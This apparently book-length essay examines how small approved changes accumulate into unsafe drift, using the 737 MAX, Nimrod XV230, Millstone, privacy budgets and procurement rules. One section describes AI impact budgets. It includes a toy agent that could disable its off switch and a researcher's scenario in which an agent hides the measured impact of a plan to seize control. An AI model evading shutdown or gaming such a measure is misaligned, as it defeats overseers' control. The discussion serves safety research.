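Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software that was new to the MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had approved the MAX by amending the type certificate it issued for the first 737 in 1967.

The MAX's software was new, so regulators could have found its fault by examining the latest change properly. Comparing the MAX with the 1967 aircraft would have shown how much had changed, and might have led to a fuller review, but it would not by itself have shown what one bad sensor could do. The crashes are therefore better evidence of the need to examine how a change interacts with the rest of the aircraft than of the danger of fifty years of small changes.

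In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to reconsider the amendment process, including whether the process assessed changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft. Congress also asked whether there should be an age limit for amending type certificates. The research organization MITRE weighed the costs and benefits of a limit and recommended against it. It suggested instead identifying the standards most critical to safety and adjusting how much manufacturers could negotiate over each one.

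In *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), a working group of regulators from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan proposed comparing a changed aircraft with a "reference type design", which would normally be the design that regulators first certified. A manufacturer could use a later design as the reference only by showing that the whole aircraft met all the standards in force on the application date, without exceptions. The group also recommended better guidance on cumulative effects.

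#### The 2026 proposal

In July 2026 an advisory committee gave the FAA more detailed definitions in its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). Under these definitions, a manufacturer would need a new certificate if "the difference between the resulting product when compared to the applicable reference type design" was extensive enough. That wording would close the gap in the present rule by testing the finished aircraft and not just the latest change. The lower test, for significance, would still compare the aircraft with its existing certified version while counting earlier relevant changes.

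The proposed limit is loose, however, so comparing a change with the original baseline would still allow considerable drift. A new certificate would be required only if the differences were so extensive that the manufacturer had to redo nearly all of its evidence of compliance. The committee's examples include going from four engines to two, and giving a helicopter a different number of rotor blades, 40 percent more weight and a new type of avionics all at once. A change in weight alone would not be enough, so the 92 percent increase in the 1997 example would not by itself require a new certificate.

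The committee would also stop counting later revisions of the safety standards when deciding whether a change is significant. This would make the test simpler, but regulators would have less reason to notice that an aircraft had fallen behind the newer standards.

The committee wrote that it "does not generally favor" the reference type design and offered its definition in case the FAA goes ahead. One concern was delay, because large projects often outlast the period for which an application is valid and must then meet newer standards. The committee feared that applying those standards to the reference as well would be so costly that manufacturers would drop planned safety improvements. As a compromise, the reference could keep the standards from the original application date even if the certificate had to meet newer ones.

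### When to replace the original baseline

An original baseline can become useless if the facts behind the first plan have changed, or if the system has improved so much that the old standard no longer protects anything, as in the simulation where software quality rose and fell. It is then better to rebaseline, which means explicitly deciding to replace the original baseline with a newly reviewed one, than to let everyone quietly ignore the original.

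The decision to set a new baseline should come from someone with the authority to approve the whole project. The library's manager could accept a 5 percent rise, but only the council could make 15 million dollars the new baseline. The council should then ask whether it would approve the entire library at that price if someone proposed it that day, and what has changed since the first vote. New facts, such as a tripling of demand, can justify a new baseline, but money already spent does not.

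The new baseline should not contain old exceptions that nobody has reconsidered. The FAA committee gives the example of an imaginary aircraft certified in 2023. It met current standards except for three rules on fire extinguishers and cargo compartments, where the regulator had let it follow older versions. It could not become a new baseline until the manufacturer had made two more changes and also brought those areas up to date. NASA did the opposite when it accepted earlier foam losses as normal.

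Feng and colleagues' BABR policy uses a stricter kind of rebaselining, in which a version can become the new benchmark only if it is better than the last one on every measure. These improvements carry over from step to step, so when the patient population is stable, a chain of benchmarks that truly satisfy the rule can never end below its starting point. Few real projects can meet this condition, because most changes make something worse. Still, the policy suggests that a new baseline needs less scrutiny when it is stricter than the old one than when it is loosened to allow what has already happened.

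Resetting the baseline too often lets cumulative drift go unnoticed again. If the council reset its baseline after every 5 percent rise, comparing a change with the "original" would be the same as the manager's step test. People should keep the first baseline on file and report the total change since then, even after they stop using it as a limit. The FAA committee would allow several reference designs on one certificate, which at least preserves the earlier ones.

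### Compare the whole result, not each change

An approver who uses the original baseline can still miss drift by comparing each change with it separately. Each of the library's fixed increases of 500,000 dollars would pass this test, because each is 5 percent of the original 10 million. An approver who compared the new total with the original would stop the second request, which would bring the cost to 11 million, or 10 percent over.

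Adding up the requests works for money, but not for changes that interact, such as removing a tank's valve and its alarm. A reviewer has to assess the tank with the new change and all earlier ones included, and check whether it still meets the original approvers' safety limit.

The current-state comparison is still necessary because it shows whether the tank in its present condition can take the next change. It also catches changes that would return an improved system to its weaker original state. A request should have to pass both tests. If it passes the current-state test but fails the baseline test, the approver should either refuse it or refer the whole system to the people who can set a new baseline.

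## Cumulative budgets for deviation, side effects and resources

An original baseline shows how far a system is from where it began, but not how much people used up along the way. If builders move a library wall and then move it back, the building matches its original drawings, but the council has paid for two moves. A cumulative budget can count both because every step draws on the same overall limit. This suits things that nobody can take back, such as spent money or disclosed secrets.

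A working budget has five parts:

| Part | In the library project | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **A measured charge for each step** | The dollars each request adds | Reviewers wave changes through as too small to count |
| **A rule for combining charges** | Add them up | Reviewers compare each charge with the limit separately, which is another step test |
| **A limit** | 1.5 million dollars | The total is just a statistic |
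| **A period** | Until the building opens | Someone can restart the count when the total gets awkward |
| **Someone who may raise the limit** | The council, by a vote | Good changes stop along with bad ones, or the manager quietly ignores the limit |

Under this budget, the contractor's first two 5 percent rises would use 1.025 million dollars. The third would bring the total to about 1.58 million, so that rise would go to the council while the library still cost about 11 million.

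Addition is the right combining rule for dollars. For other quantities it can overstate the total or badly understate it.

### Privacy loss

A hospital that publishes statistics about its patients reveals a little about each of them with every figure. Differential privacy, the subject of a standard monograph by Dwork and Roth (2014), *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, is a way to measure and limit that loss. The hospital adds random noise to each answer. Let x and x′ be two versions of its database that differ in one patient's record, let M be the noisy procedure, and let S be any set of possible answers. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such x, x′ and S:

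Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) is the amount each answer uses from the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, one patient's record can make any answer at most about 10.5 percent more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Someone who sees the answer therefore learns very little about that patient. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

Basic composition, the simplest rule for combining privacy losses, adds them together. A hundred queries with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, one patient's record could then make some set of answers 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the overall limit to a sum of money that the designer divides among the parts of a system. Giving one part more of the budget makes its answers more accurate but leaves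 less for the others, so the designer has to judge which parts matter most.

Adding the charges assumes that every answer leaks as much as it can and that all the leaks point the same way. In practice, the noise makes some answers suggest that a patient is in the data and others suggest the opposite, so much of the evidence cancels out. Smith (2025), in *Advanced Composition*, explains that addition is the best possible rule if the guarantee must hold without exception. If the designer accepts a small probability δ (delta) that it fails, the total grows only with roughly the square root of the number of queries. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) credits this result, called advanced composition, to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. For k queries that cost ε each:

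total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With 100 queries at 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05, so the total is about 5.9 instead of 10. The factor of 22,000 falls to about 350. A hospital with a limit of 10 could answer 241 queries under this rule, compared with 100 under simple addition. For fewer than 29 queries at these settings, simple addition gives the lower total, so the hospital can use that instead.

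Both rules hold even if someone chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Approvers need the same protection, since later requests usually depend on what happened to earlier ones. But they rarely have a theorem for how the amounts of the budget used by each approval combine.

### Public contracts and nuclear plants

European procurement law and American nuclear regulation both limit successive changes, but neither puts every change under one firm total.

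Public authorities in the European Union normally have to hold a competition for large contracts. An authority could defeat the purpose by awarding a modest contract and then expanding it. Article 72 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) therefore lists the changes that an authority can make without a new competition.

Some large changes qualify because they are necessary and switching contractors would be impractical, or because a diligent authority could not have foreseen the need. Each can raise the price by up to 50 percent of the original contract value. If there are several, the cap applies "to the value of each modification", not to their sum. Four changes worth 5 million euros each could therefore triple the price of a 10 million euro library without exceeding the cap.

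Small changes need no such justification, but their combined net value must stay below 10 percent of the original contract value for services and supplies, or 15 percent for construction, and also below a separate monetary threshold. The library's third 5 percent rise would fail this test.

The directive limits the total of small changes but not of large ones, which face other checks. To make a large change, the authority must have one of the accepted reasons and publish a notice. The directive also forbids successive large changes "aimed at circumventing" it, but that depends on intent, which is hard to prove.

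Other changes have no price cap. An authority can make any change that the original contract clearly provided for, as long as it does not alter the contract's overall nature. It can also make any change that is not "substantial". One test works like a comparison with an original baseline, since a change is substantial if other bidders would have taken part, or a different bid could have won, had the change been in the first tender.

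American nuclear regulators use risk as the charge. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also called Regulatory Guide 1.174, the main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages the reactor's core. The commission would not normally consider a change that adds more than 1 in 100,000. Smaller increases fall into two groups, shown here beside the European rules:

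| Change | Limit on each change | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| **EU: necessary or unforeseeable** | 50 percent of the original contract value | None |
| **EU: small** | Must fit within the total | Below 10 percent of the original value, or 15 percent for construction |
| **US nuclear: small risk increase** | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year | Plant's total risk below 1 in 10,000 a year |
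| **US nuclear: very small risk increase** | Below 1 in a million a year | No firm limit |

The guide applies similar limits, each ten times stricter, to accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can take protective action.

The last row is the weak point. Suppose a plant starts with a total risk of 5 in 100,000. Fifty-six changes that each add 9 in 10 million would take it past 1 in 10,000, although each would be too small to require a calculation of the total. Under a softer safeguard in the guide, the operator should focus on reducing risk if there are signs that the total may be "considerably higher" than 1 in 10,000. Operators should also track the cumulative effect of their changes and report any changes that are not yet in the plant's risk model.

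That model is the main advantage of the guide's method over a running sum. It should include all earlier changes, so each new calculation covers the current plant. An accurate model would show that removing an alarm is dangerous once the backup valve is gone. The guide acknowledges that some combined effects are hard to model.

The two sets of rules also treat offsetting differently. The European limit on small changes applies to their net value, so an authority could cut a 2 million euro reading room, add a 2 million euro car park and record no net change. It would still have to show that it had not altered the contract's overall nature. Nuclear operators can combine changes that raise risk with others that lower it, but they should not make a fairly likely accident more likely in return for protection against an unlikely one, such as an earthquake.

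The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its limits "intentionally blurry" because it wants discretion and the risk estimates are approximate. But operators who approve their own changes must treat them as firm limits. This is sensible because the people using a budget have the strongest reasons to interpret its limit generously.

### Impact units for an AI agent

In 2018 Alex Turner proposed giving an AI agent a fixed number of "impact units" and deducting from them for each action. *Conservative Agency*, a later paper he co-wrote, penalizes each action but does not cap the total.

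Turner measured an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals, including goals it does not have. For each goal, the method compares how well the agent could do after the action with how well it could do after waiting. It then averages the sizes of the differences. Gaining options counts as much as losing them, so an agent would pay for acquiring power as well as for breaking things. One unit is the impact of something trivial, such as running a machine that makes a single paperclip. With a budget of N units, the agent scores a plan like this:

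score = reward − total impact ÷ (N × impact of making one paperclip)

The reward is never more than 1, and doing nothing has no impact. Any plan that uses more than N units therefore scores below zero, and doing nothing scores higher. The agent cannot recover units by reversing an earlier effect, because the reversal also counts as impact. In one toy example, an agent that expected people to switch it off could have disabled the switch, but this would have used 1.9 times its whole budget, so it left the switch alone.

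Turner suggested starting with a very small budget and raising it until the agent became useful. The risk, which Turner acknowledged, is that nobody knows what new plans an extra unit of budget will allow until the agent has it.

In the discussion that followed, one researcher doubted that the agent could do anything useful, since almost any action might slightly change the chance that people would switch it off, and that could use up the budget. Another described an agent that first builds a device to delay itself in certain circumstances. The delay would cancel out the measured effect of each step in a long plan to seize control, so the agent could carry out the plan using almost none of its budget.

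The total also depended on how finely someone divided the agent's work into actions. Splitting a change into smaller pieces makes approval easier under the library's step test, but here it could raise the total for the same work. Turner later worked on a version without this flaw and came to describe the main aim as penalizing an agent for gaining power. The experiments used only tiny grid worlds, so the proposal is better evidence of how hard it is to define what counts against such a budget than of how well the budget would work.

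### Successive updates to AI models

Defining how much to count against a budget is easier for changes to a model than for everything an agent does to the world. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) measured how often an update to a language model changes decisions it was not supposed to affect.

Before training an update, the developer declares which inputs it should affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of that declaration so that nobody can alter it later. This matters because a developer who drew the boundary afterwards could put every change inside it. The developer then runs the old and new models on the same inputs and counts how often they decide differently outside the declared area. The share of all inputs on which this happens is the update's leakage, ℓ. After T updates:

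drift outside all the declared areas ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

Here drift means the share of inputs on which the first and last models decide differently. The bound holds because if the two models differ on an input, at least one update in between must have changed the decision, so the sum counts that input at least once. The updates do not have to be independent for this to hold.

If each update can change the model's decisions on up to a share ε of inputs, the bound on total change reaches 100 percent after about 1/ε updates and no longer rules anything out. At 5 percent per update, this takes twenty updates. The original and final models may still differ much less than the bound allows, because several updates can change the same decisions or reverse one another.

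Usama and Qadir tested the bound by applying four updates in a row to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The anchored updates used extra training to keep each new model's decisions close to the old one's.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Drift after four ordinary updates** | 19.0 percent | 41.1 percent |
| **Drift after four anchored updates** | 4.3 percent | 5.8 percent |
| **Bound for the anchored updates, adding each one's leakage** | 12.0 percent | 17.6 percent |
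| **Bound for the anchored updates, comparing first and last models** | 5.2 percent | 6.8 percent |

The sum was about three times the actual drift, while a direct comparison came close to it. A developer who still has the first model should therefore compare it directly with the latest one. The sum is more useful for planning, because the developer can use it to work out how many more updates of a given size will fit within the limit.

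Neither bound covers changes inside the declared areas, and these areas add up across updates. If ten updates each declared a different tenth of the inputs, no inputs would remain outside the declared areas. The method also works only for outputs that resemble decisions, such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, just processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of an unchanged model's responses.

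#### Sharing out the risk of error

A developer can also budget for the chance of approving a bad change. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. Each rewrite has to pass a test on a sample of tasks, but a bad rewrite might pass by luck.

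Cai and colleagues proved that if the error probabilities of all the tests add up to no more than 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the final agent's average performance beats the original's by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each adopted rewrite. This holds even when later rewrites depend on earlier ones, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same.

Splitting a 5 percent error limit equally across twenty rewrites would allow each test an error probability of 0.25 percent. If each test instead allowed 5 percent, the limit on the chance of any error would be 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one could be as high as 64 percent.

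An equal split requires the developer to know how many rewrites there will be. Usama and Qadir avoid this requirement for model updates by giving update number t 6/(π²t²) of the total. From a total of 5 percent, the first update gets about 3 percent, the second 0.76 percent and the tenth 0.03 percent. The shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however many updates there are, but later updates need more evidence to pass.

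An error budget does not limit how much the agent changes, since the agent can get worse at some tasks while its average performance rises. Cai and colleagues therefore give a separate bound on the accumulated change in performance, which counts both gains and losses on each task. That bound grows with every rewrite the agent adopts, so a developer who wants to cap the total change still has to set the cap.

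### Where budgets fail

#### Harms that do not add

Measuring each change's added rupture risk against the original design and summing the results would fail for the pressure tank. Under this method, a budget of 2 percentage points would let the company remove both the valve and the alarm.

The budget would work if the company measured each removal against the tank as it was at the time. Removing the alarm after the valve was gone would then use 99 points. Points measured this way always add up to the total change, even when the changes interact, because each measurement starts where the last one ended. But the points have to measure the harm itself, because a limit of two removed safeguards would have allowed both removals.

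An average can also hide a concentrated harm. In one of Usama and Qadir's tests, an update to some of a model's facts changed only 5.3 percent of decisions outside the update's declared area, but about 90 percent of decisions on closely related questions. They recommend certifying important groups of inputs separately. The same reasoning supports separate budgets for harms that nobody would trade against each other, as in the nuclear rule about likely and unlikely accidents.

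#### Charges that people can game

When using up a budget has consequences, people look for changes that have a large effect but use little of the budget. A public authority might describe a change as unforeseeable to avoid the cap on small changes, and a company might buy only shops too small to count towards its running total.

The person who wants a change should therefore not be the only one to estimate how much of the budget it will use. Checking the estimate later also helps. Nuclear operators are supposed to monitor equipment after a change and use the results in later applications. If the library's manager found that a contractor's changes regularly used more of the budget than estimated, the manager could deduct the difference from what remains.

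#### Budgets that people treat as entitlements

After two rises, the library's manager would have 475,000 dollars left and might approve a weak request because the money was available. A budget should therefore supplement the step test rather than replace it. Regulatory Guide 1.174 follows this principle. Under the guide, the benefits of a change should be in proportion to the risk it adds, even when the risk is within the limits.

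When a budget limits deviation from a plan, leaving some of it unspent is usually a good result. By contrast, a hospital that uses only half of its privacy budget has published noisier statistics than it needed to, so it may be right to spend the rest.

#### Resets

A yearly limit of 10 on privacy loss allows a total loss of 100 over ten years by simple addition, and resetting the limit each year does not make a patient's disclosed information private again. Regular resets make sense only if the harm fades or someone repairs it.

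Revising a plan can have the same effect as resetting the budget. If every revised plan for the library came with a new allowance of 1.5 million dollars, ten revisions would allow 15 million. Only the unspent balance should carry over to the new plan, including when an AI agent revises its own plan partway through a task.

A full reset of the budget is reasonable after a proper rebaselining. Under the European directive, an authority that wants a change outside the permitted categories must hold a new competition. The resulting contract starts with a new allowance, but only after other companies have had a chance to bid for the enlarged job.

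## Configuration baselines and periodic whole-system review

An original baseline and a cumulative budget are useful only if someone knows the system's current state. Configuration management is the engineering discipline of keeping an accurate record of a system and of every approved change to it. The US military developed it in the 1950s and 1960s for missiles and aircraft that contractors kept altering, and it is now also routine in power stations and software.

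### How configuration management works

A company that managed its pressure tank this way would take five steps:

1. Identify the items. Engineers list everything they intend to control, such as the tank, the backup valve, the alarm, the pressure settings and the shutdown procedure. Each gets a number and a version.
2. Approve a baseline. The people responsible for the tank review the whole set on a given date and freeze it.
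3. Send changes to a control board. A team that wants to remove the valve must say which items this affects. Engineers, operators and safety specialists then accept or reject the request.
4. Record the status of each change. The register shows what the board has approved, what workers have installed and what is still open.
5. Audit the real tank against the record. A physical audit checks that the right parts are there, and a functional audit checks that they do what the requirements demand.

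Without audits, the register can become wrong while everyone still trusts it. *Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) describes a refinery fire in June 2000, which started when a pipe fitting failed and released a cloud of vapour. Workers had fitted the part incorrectly in the 1950s, insulation hid it, and nobody corrected the drawings. Someone later removed a valve, which left the pipework without enough support. In the 11 weeks before the fire, operators tried to start the unit 19 times, and the repeated stress probably helped break the weakened pipe. A safety report revised in 1997 and 1998 had described the unit's controls as adequate to prevent a major accident.

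### Millstone

The Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut came to differ from its documents even though a federal regulator oversaw it. A US nuclear plant's licence depends on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, how its owner will run it and why that is safe. In the 1990s owners could make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first, if the changes raised no safety question the commission had not reviewed. Owners also had to keep the report up to date.

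When Millstone's Unit 1 shut down for refuelling, its staff routinely moved the whole reactor core into the spent fuel pool, although the plant's documents described moving about a third of the core as the normal case. Staff also sometimes moved fuel sooner after shutdown than the documents allowed. Each refuelling resembled the last, so comparing it with recent practice would have shown nothing unusual. An engineer at the company objected after comparing the practice with the licence instead.

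Further checks found many other discrepancies between the plant and its documents. By the spring of 1996 all three units were out of service, and the commission required independent contractors to verify the owner's corrections before any reactor could restart. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but the owner retired Unit 1.

The fuel transfers caused no accident, and in November 1995 the commission amended the licence to allow full-core transfers. Millstone is therefore better evidence that people no longer knew the plant's actual state than that the plant had become dangerous. But until someone compared the plant with its documents, neither the owner nor the commission could tell which discrepancies were serious. In October 1996 the commission asked the owners of other US nuclear plants to explain how they knew their plants matched their design documents.

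### What a perfect record leaves out

A company can follow all five steps correctly and still end up with a dangerous plant. Suppose a control room has 60 alarms, and over ten years the board approves 30 modifications that each add four more. The register correctly lists all 180 alarms, and each one passes its functional audit. But during an emergency, a single operator may have to make sense of dozens of them at once. The register never included the operator's workload, so no one ever submitted a request to triple the number of alarms that one person has to watch.

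The register makes it easy to find out how much has changed since the baseline, but somebody still has to judge whether the result is safe. The change process can make that judgment less likely, because people who see a signed form may assume that someone has already made it. *Misuse of management of change* (2021), published by Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, describes an operator with a leak in the hydraulic system that controlled a safety valve on a subsea gas line. Instead of repairing the leak, the operator used its change process to bypass the system and lock the valve open, so it could no longer close in an emergency. Another operator used the process to put off replacing degraded fire protection on a pressure vessel. Both operators reversed their changes after NOPSEMA intervened.

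### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to design flaws that manufacturers introduced at three stages.

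| Date | Change | What it added to the fire hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **About 1969** | A duct that carried hot air from one engine to start another | A pipe at about 400 degrees Celsius in a bay full of fuel pipes |
| **About 1979** | An extra cooling pack for the electronics, which drew on the same hot air | The duct was now hot during flight and not only when engines were starting |
| **About 1989** | Permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling | Fuel could overflow in flight and get into the bay |

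A column from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) explains how in-flight refuelling made the older hazard worse. If a tank overfilled on the ground, its relief valve spilled the excess fuel onto the tarmac. In the air, the excess blew along the side of the aircraft, and some entered through gaps between panels. In-flight refuelling also used higher pressures, which made the pipe couplings more likely to leak.

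Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the exact source of the fuel is uncertain. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow was the most likely source, followed by a leaking coupling. In either case, the fire needed both the fuel and the hot duct.

Haddon-Cave considered each of the three stages a design flaw in itself, so Nimrod is not a pure example of acceptable steps leading to an unacceptable whole. Running such a hot duct past fuel pipes was a poor idea in 1969, before anyone had modified the aircraft. A better check at any stage might have prevented the accident.

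The fleet also changed in ways that nobody approved. According to SPE, fuel leaks rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, an average increase of about 10 percent a year. An aircraft flying 400 hours a year would have gone from one leak every five years to about seven in the same period. Ground crews repaired the leaks one at a time and came to see them as inevitable in an old aircraft. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, which reproduces part of the review, records that nobody was monitoring the trend in leaks or analysing past failures of the ducts. Haddon-Cave wrote that the bursting of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

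#### The safety case

The Ministry of Defence did review the whole aircraft. Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod team prepared one between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The safety case listed the danger from the hot duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems handed over its work with 40 percent of the hazards still open, including H73, and did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports, and the ministry's team then classed H73 as "Tolerable".

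Haddon-Cave criticized both individuals and organizations. He also described a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. He returned to the point in a 2013 speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, where he listed "success-engendered optimism" among twelve parallels with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

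Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Nobody can prove that, but it is plausible, because the bay contained fuel couplings and an exposed duct hot enough to ignite jet fuel. The reviewers had listed the right hazard but did not assess it properly, which they could have done without a sophisticated theory of how changes interact.

### A method for finding creeping change

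Nimrod's rising leak rate is an example of creeping change. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) describes others from offshore oil and gas platforms. On one, the steel under a fire refuge had corroded so badly that the refuge was standing on blocks. On another, workers had put a scaffolding pole directly in front of a nozzle meant to spray a pressure vessel during a fire.

No control board would have seen the corrosion, because it was not a proposed change. In other cases, the paperwork exists but nobody reviews it together. Offshore operators can write a risk assessment that lets production continue while a safeguard is out of order. Goff and colleagues warn that when several of these assessments are in force at once, their combined effect is hard to judge. Creeping change is therefore broader than cumulative drift, since it includes unapproved changes as well as those approved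 separately.

The UK Health and Safety Laboratory, where all three worked, developed a method for finding both kinds. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes the method, which is based on an ordinary hazard identification study, or HAZID, in which a team uses a list of keywords to think of what could go wrong.

To prepare, the organizers choose what to study, which should be large enough for many changes to have built up, such as a whole site. They collect drawings and photographs of it and invite engineers from several fields, managers, and the people who operate and maintain the equipment. Everyone gets the keywords and a short explanation of creeping change.

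The keywords cover equipment, processes, the workforce and ageing, and some come with open questions. In a later version, these questions include whether leaks are increasing, what proportion of alarms people ignore, and whether changes are concentrated in one part of the system.

In the session, a chair with some independence from the site takes the team through the list while someone else takes notes. The people in the room differ widely in rank, so the chair has to assure them that they can speak freely. For each problem, the team records the possible consequences, the existing safeguards and what to do next. Every action has an owner, a deadline and a priority.

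#### What the trials found

Goff and Holroyd tested the method at three sites owned by the energy company Centrica: a gas-fired power station, an onshore gas terminal and an offshore gas store. Each study took a day. Between them, the teams found a safety study that had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another job, a new design with no input from human factors specialists, and problems keeping plant diagrams up to date. They also found that they needed rules for overriding automatic shutdowns.

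The terminal was the most demanding test. Its owners had updated their hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a detailed examination of how each part of a plant could depart from its intended operation, after an earlier incident. The creeping change team found fewer problems there than at the other sites, but some came from recent changes made to solve other problems.

In the 2025 application, the energy company E.ON and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adapted the method for E.ON's many small generating sites. *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, at one site. The team learned that someone had moved a fire system's heat detector away from a boiler because normal heat kept setting it off. The manufacturer had advised on the new position,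 but the team was concerned that the detector might now miss a real fire. The team asked for an updated fire risk assessment and an independent study of whether the detector would still work.

This version left out most of the changes that are central to cumulative drift. If a change had gone through E.ON's formal approval process, the team normally assumed it was safe and did not discuss it. E.ON audits that process, but the audits can show only that each change received a proper step test.

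In one useful exception, a question about whether the site had seen many changes led the team to a heat recovery boiler. All the changes to it had gone through the approval process, but there were so many that the team recommended revalidating the boiler's HAZOP with all of them included.

The team also considered only the previous five years, because people could not be expected to remember further back. A 2005 review of the Nimrod with the same limit would have missed all three design changes. Repeating the review every five years will cover new changes, but not those made before the period the first review covered.

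The trials are good evidence that a group of well-chosen people can find overlooked problems in a day, but weak evidence that the method prevents accidents or works better than the alternatives. The people who developed or used the method also reported the results, and no comparable site had an ordinary review of the same length. Holroyd and colleagues describe better communication and a more questioning attitude among the participants, but did not measure whether the site became safer.

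### When to hold a review

The simplest way to trigger a whole-system review is to schedule one at fixed intervals. US workplace safety rules require companies that handle large quantities of hazardous chemicals to update and revalidate their hazard analyses at least every five years. Many countries, including those in the European Union, require a safety review of nuclear plants at least every ten years. The United States instead relies mainly on continuous oversight and licence renewal.

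A chemical company can meet the five-year rule by updating its previous analysis to match the current process. The nuclear review held every ten years normally also compares the plant with modern standards and considers the combined effect of any shortcomings, so it comes closer to testing whether the plant would win approval today.

If a dangerous combination of changes is equally likely to arise at any time, it will last on average for half the interval before the next review begins. That is two and a half years under a five-year rule and five years under a ten-year rule. A plant that changes quickly may need a review sooner, and there are several ways to trigger one:

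| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed interval** | Every five years | A burst of changes just after a review |
| **Number of changes** | Every twenty approved changes | Corrosion and other changes that nobody records |
| **Size of the total change** | Cost 15 percent above the original | Anything that the chosen measure leaves out |
| **Loss of a listed safeguard** | Removal of a backup valve | Many small changes that leave every safeguard in place |

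A rule of one review per twenty changes ties the review schedule to the pace of work. A plant that makes four changes a year would have a review every five years, while one that makes forty would have one every six months. But under this rule a new light switch counts as much as a missing valve, and a manager could delay the review by combining several changes in one request. Goff and Holroyd recommend an extra review when a site has had many or compound changes, but do not specify how many.

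The size of the total change is a better trigger for a review when people can measure it. The library's price provides that measure, but no single number shows how far a chemical plant has moved from its design. Aircraft regulators have the same difficulty in deciding when a design has changed enough to need a new certificate. A risk model can provide a number, but it covers only the hazards its builders thought to include.

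The list of safeguards comes from a proposal that NOPSEMA supported in 2021. Operators would list the safeguards whose loss or removal required a revised safety case, and would have to justify the revision to the regulator before making the change. For example, an operator could no longer lock a listed safety valve open on its own authority.

It makes sense to combine a fixed maximum interval with at least one trigger for an earlier review. E.ON intends to review its sites every five years and is planning a yearly questionnaire for high-risk sites, which could bring a review forward. The maximum interval should apply even at a site with few recorded changes, because equipment ages and experienced staff leave even when nobody records it.

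### The cost of reviews

According to SPE, the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost about 400,000 pounds. It missed the most important hazard. A company might reasonably prefer to spend that money on repairs.

Much of the effort in a whole-system review can come from examining everything in equal detail. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were long and repetitive, with as much attention to minor hazards as to catastrophic ones. Lindblom's doubt that anyone can review a whole government budget applies to reviews of this kind. Safety reviewers can instead start with the few things that could destroy an aircraft, such as a fire where the crew cannot reach it, without weighing every part against every other.

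A quick screening study can also show where a longer one is worthwhile, though it cannot replace it. At E.ON's site, a creeping change study identified a boiler that needed a longer study. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) recommends about a day for a creeping change study and says that updating a HAZOP typically takes several days or weeks. A one-day study with fifteen people would use 15 working days of staff time, while a three-week HAZOP with six people would use 90.

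### Blind spots inherited from the last review

A review that starts from the previous report can repeat that report's mistakes. Haddon-Cave called many safety cases for old equipment "archaeological exercises" because their writers dug through decades of design documents and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and age. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the right process but seldom whether the conclusions were true.

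Reviewers can avoid some of this by starting with the equipment. Haddon-Cave endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, who thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that someone should have written when the system was new. They recommended looking at the risks from the point of view of the people who operate the system.

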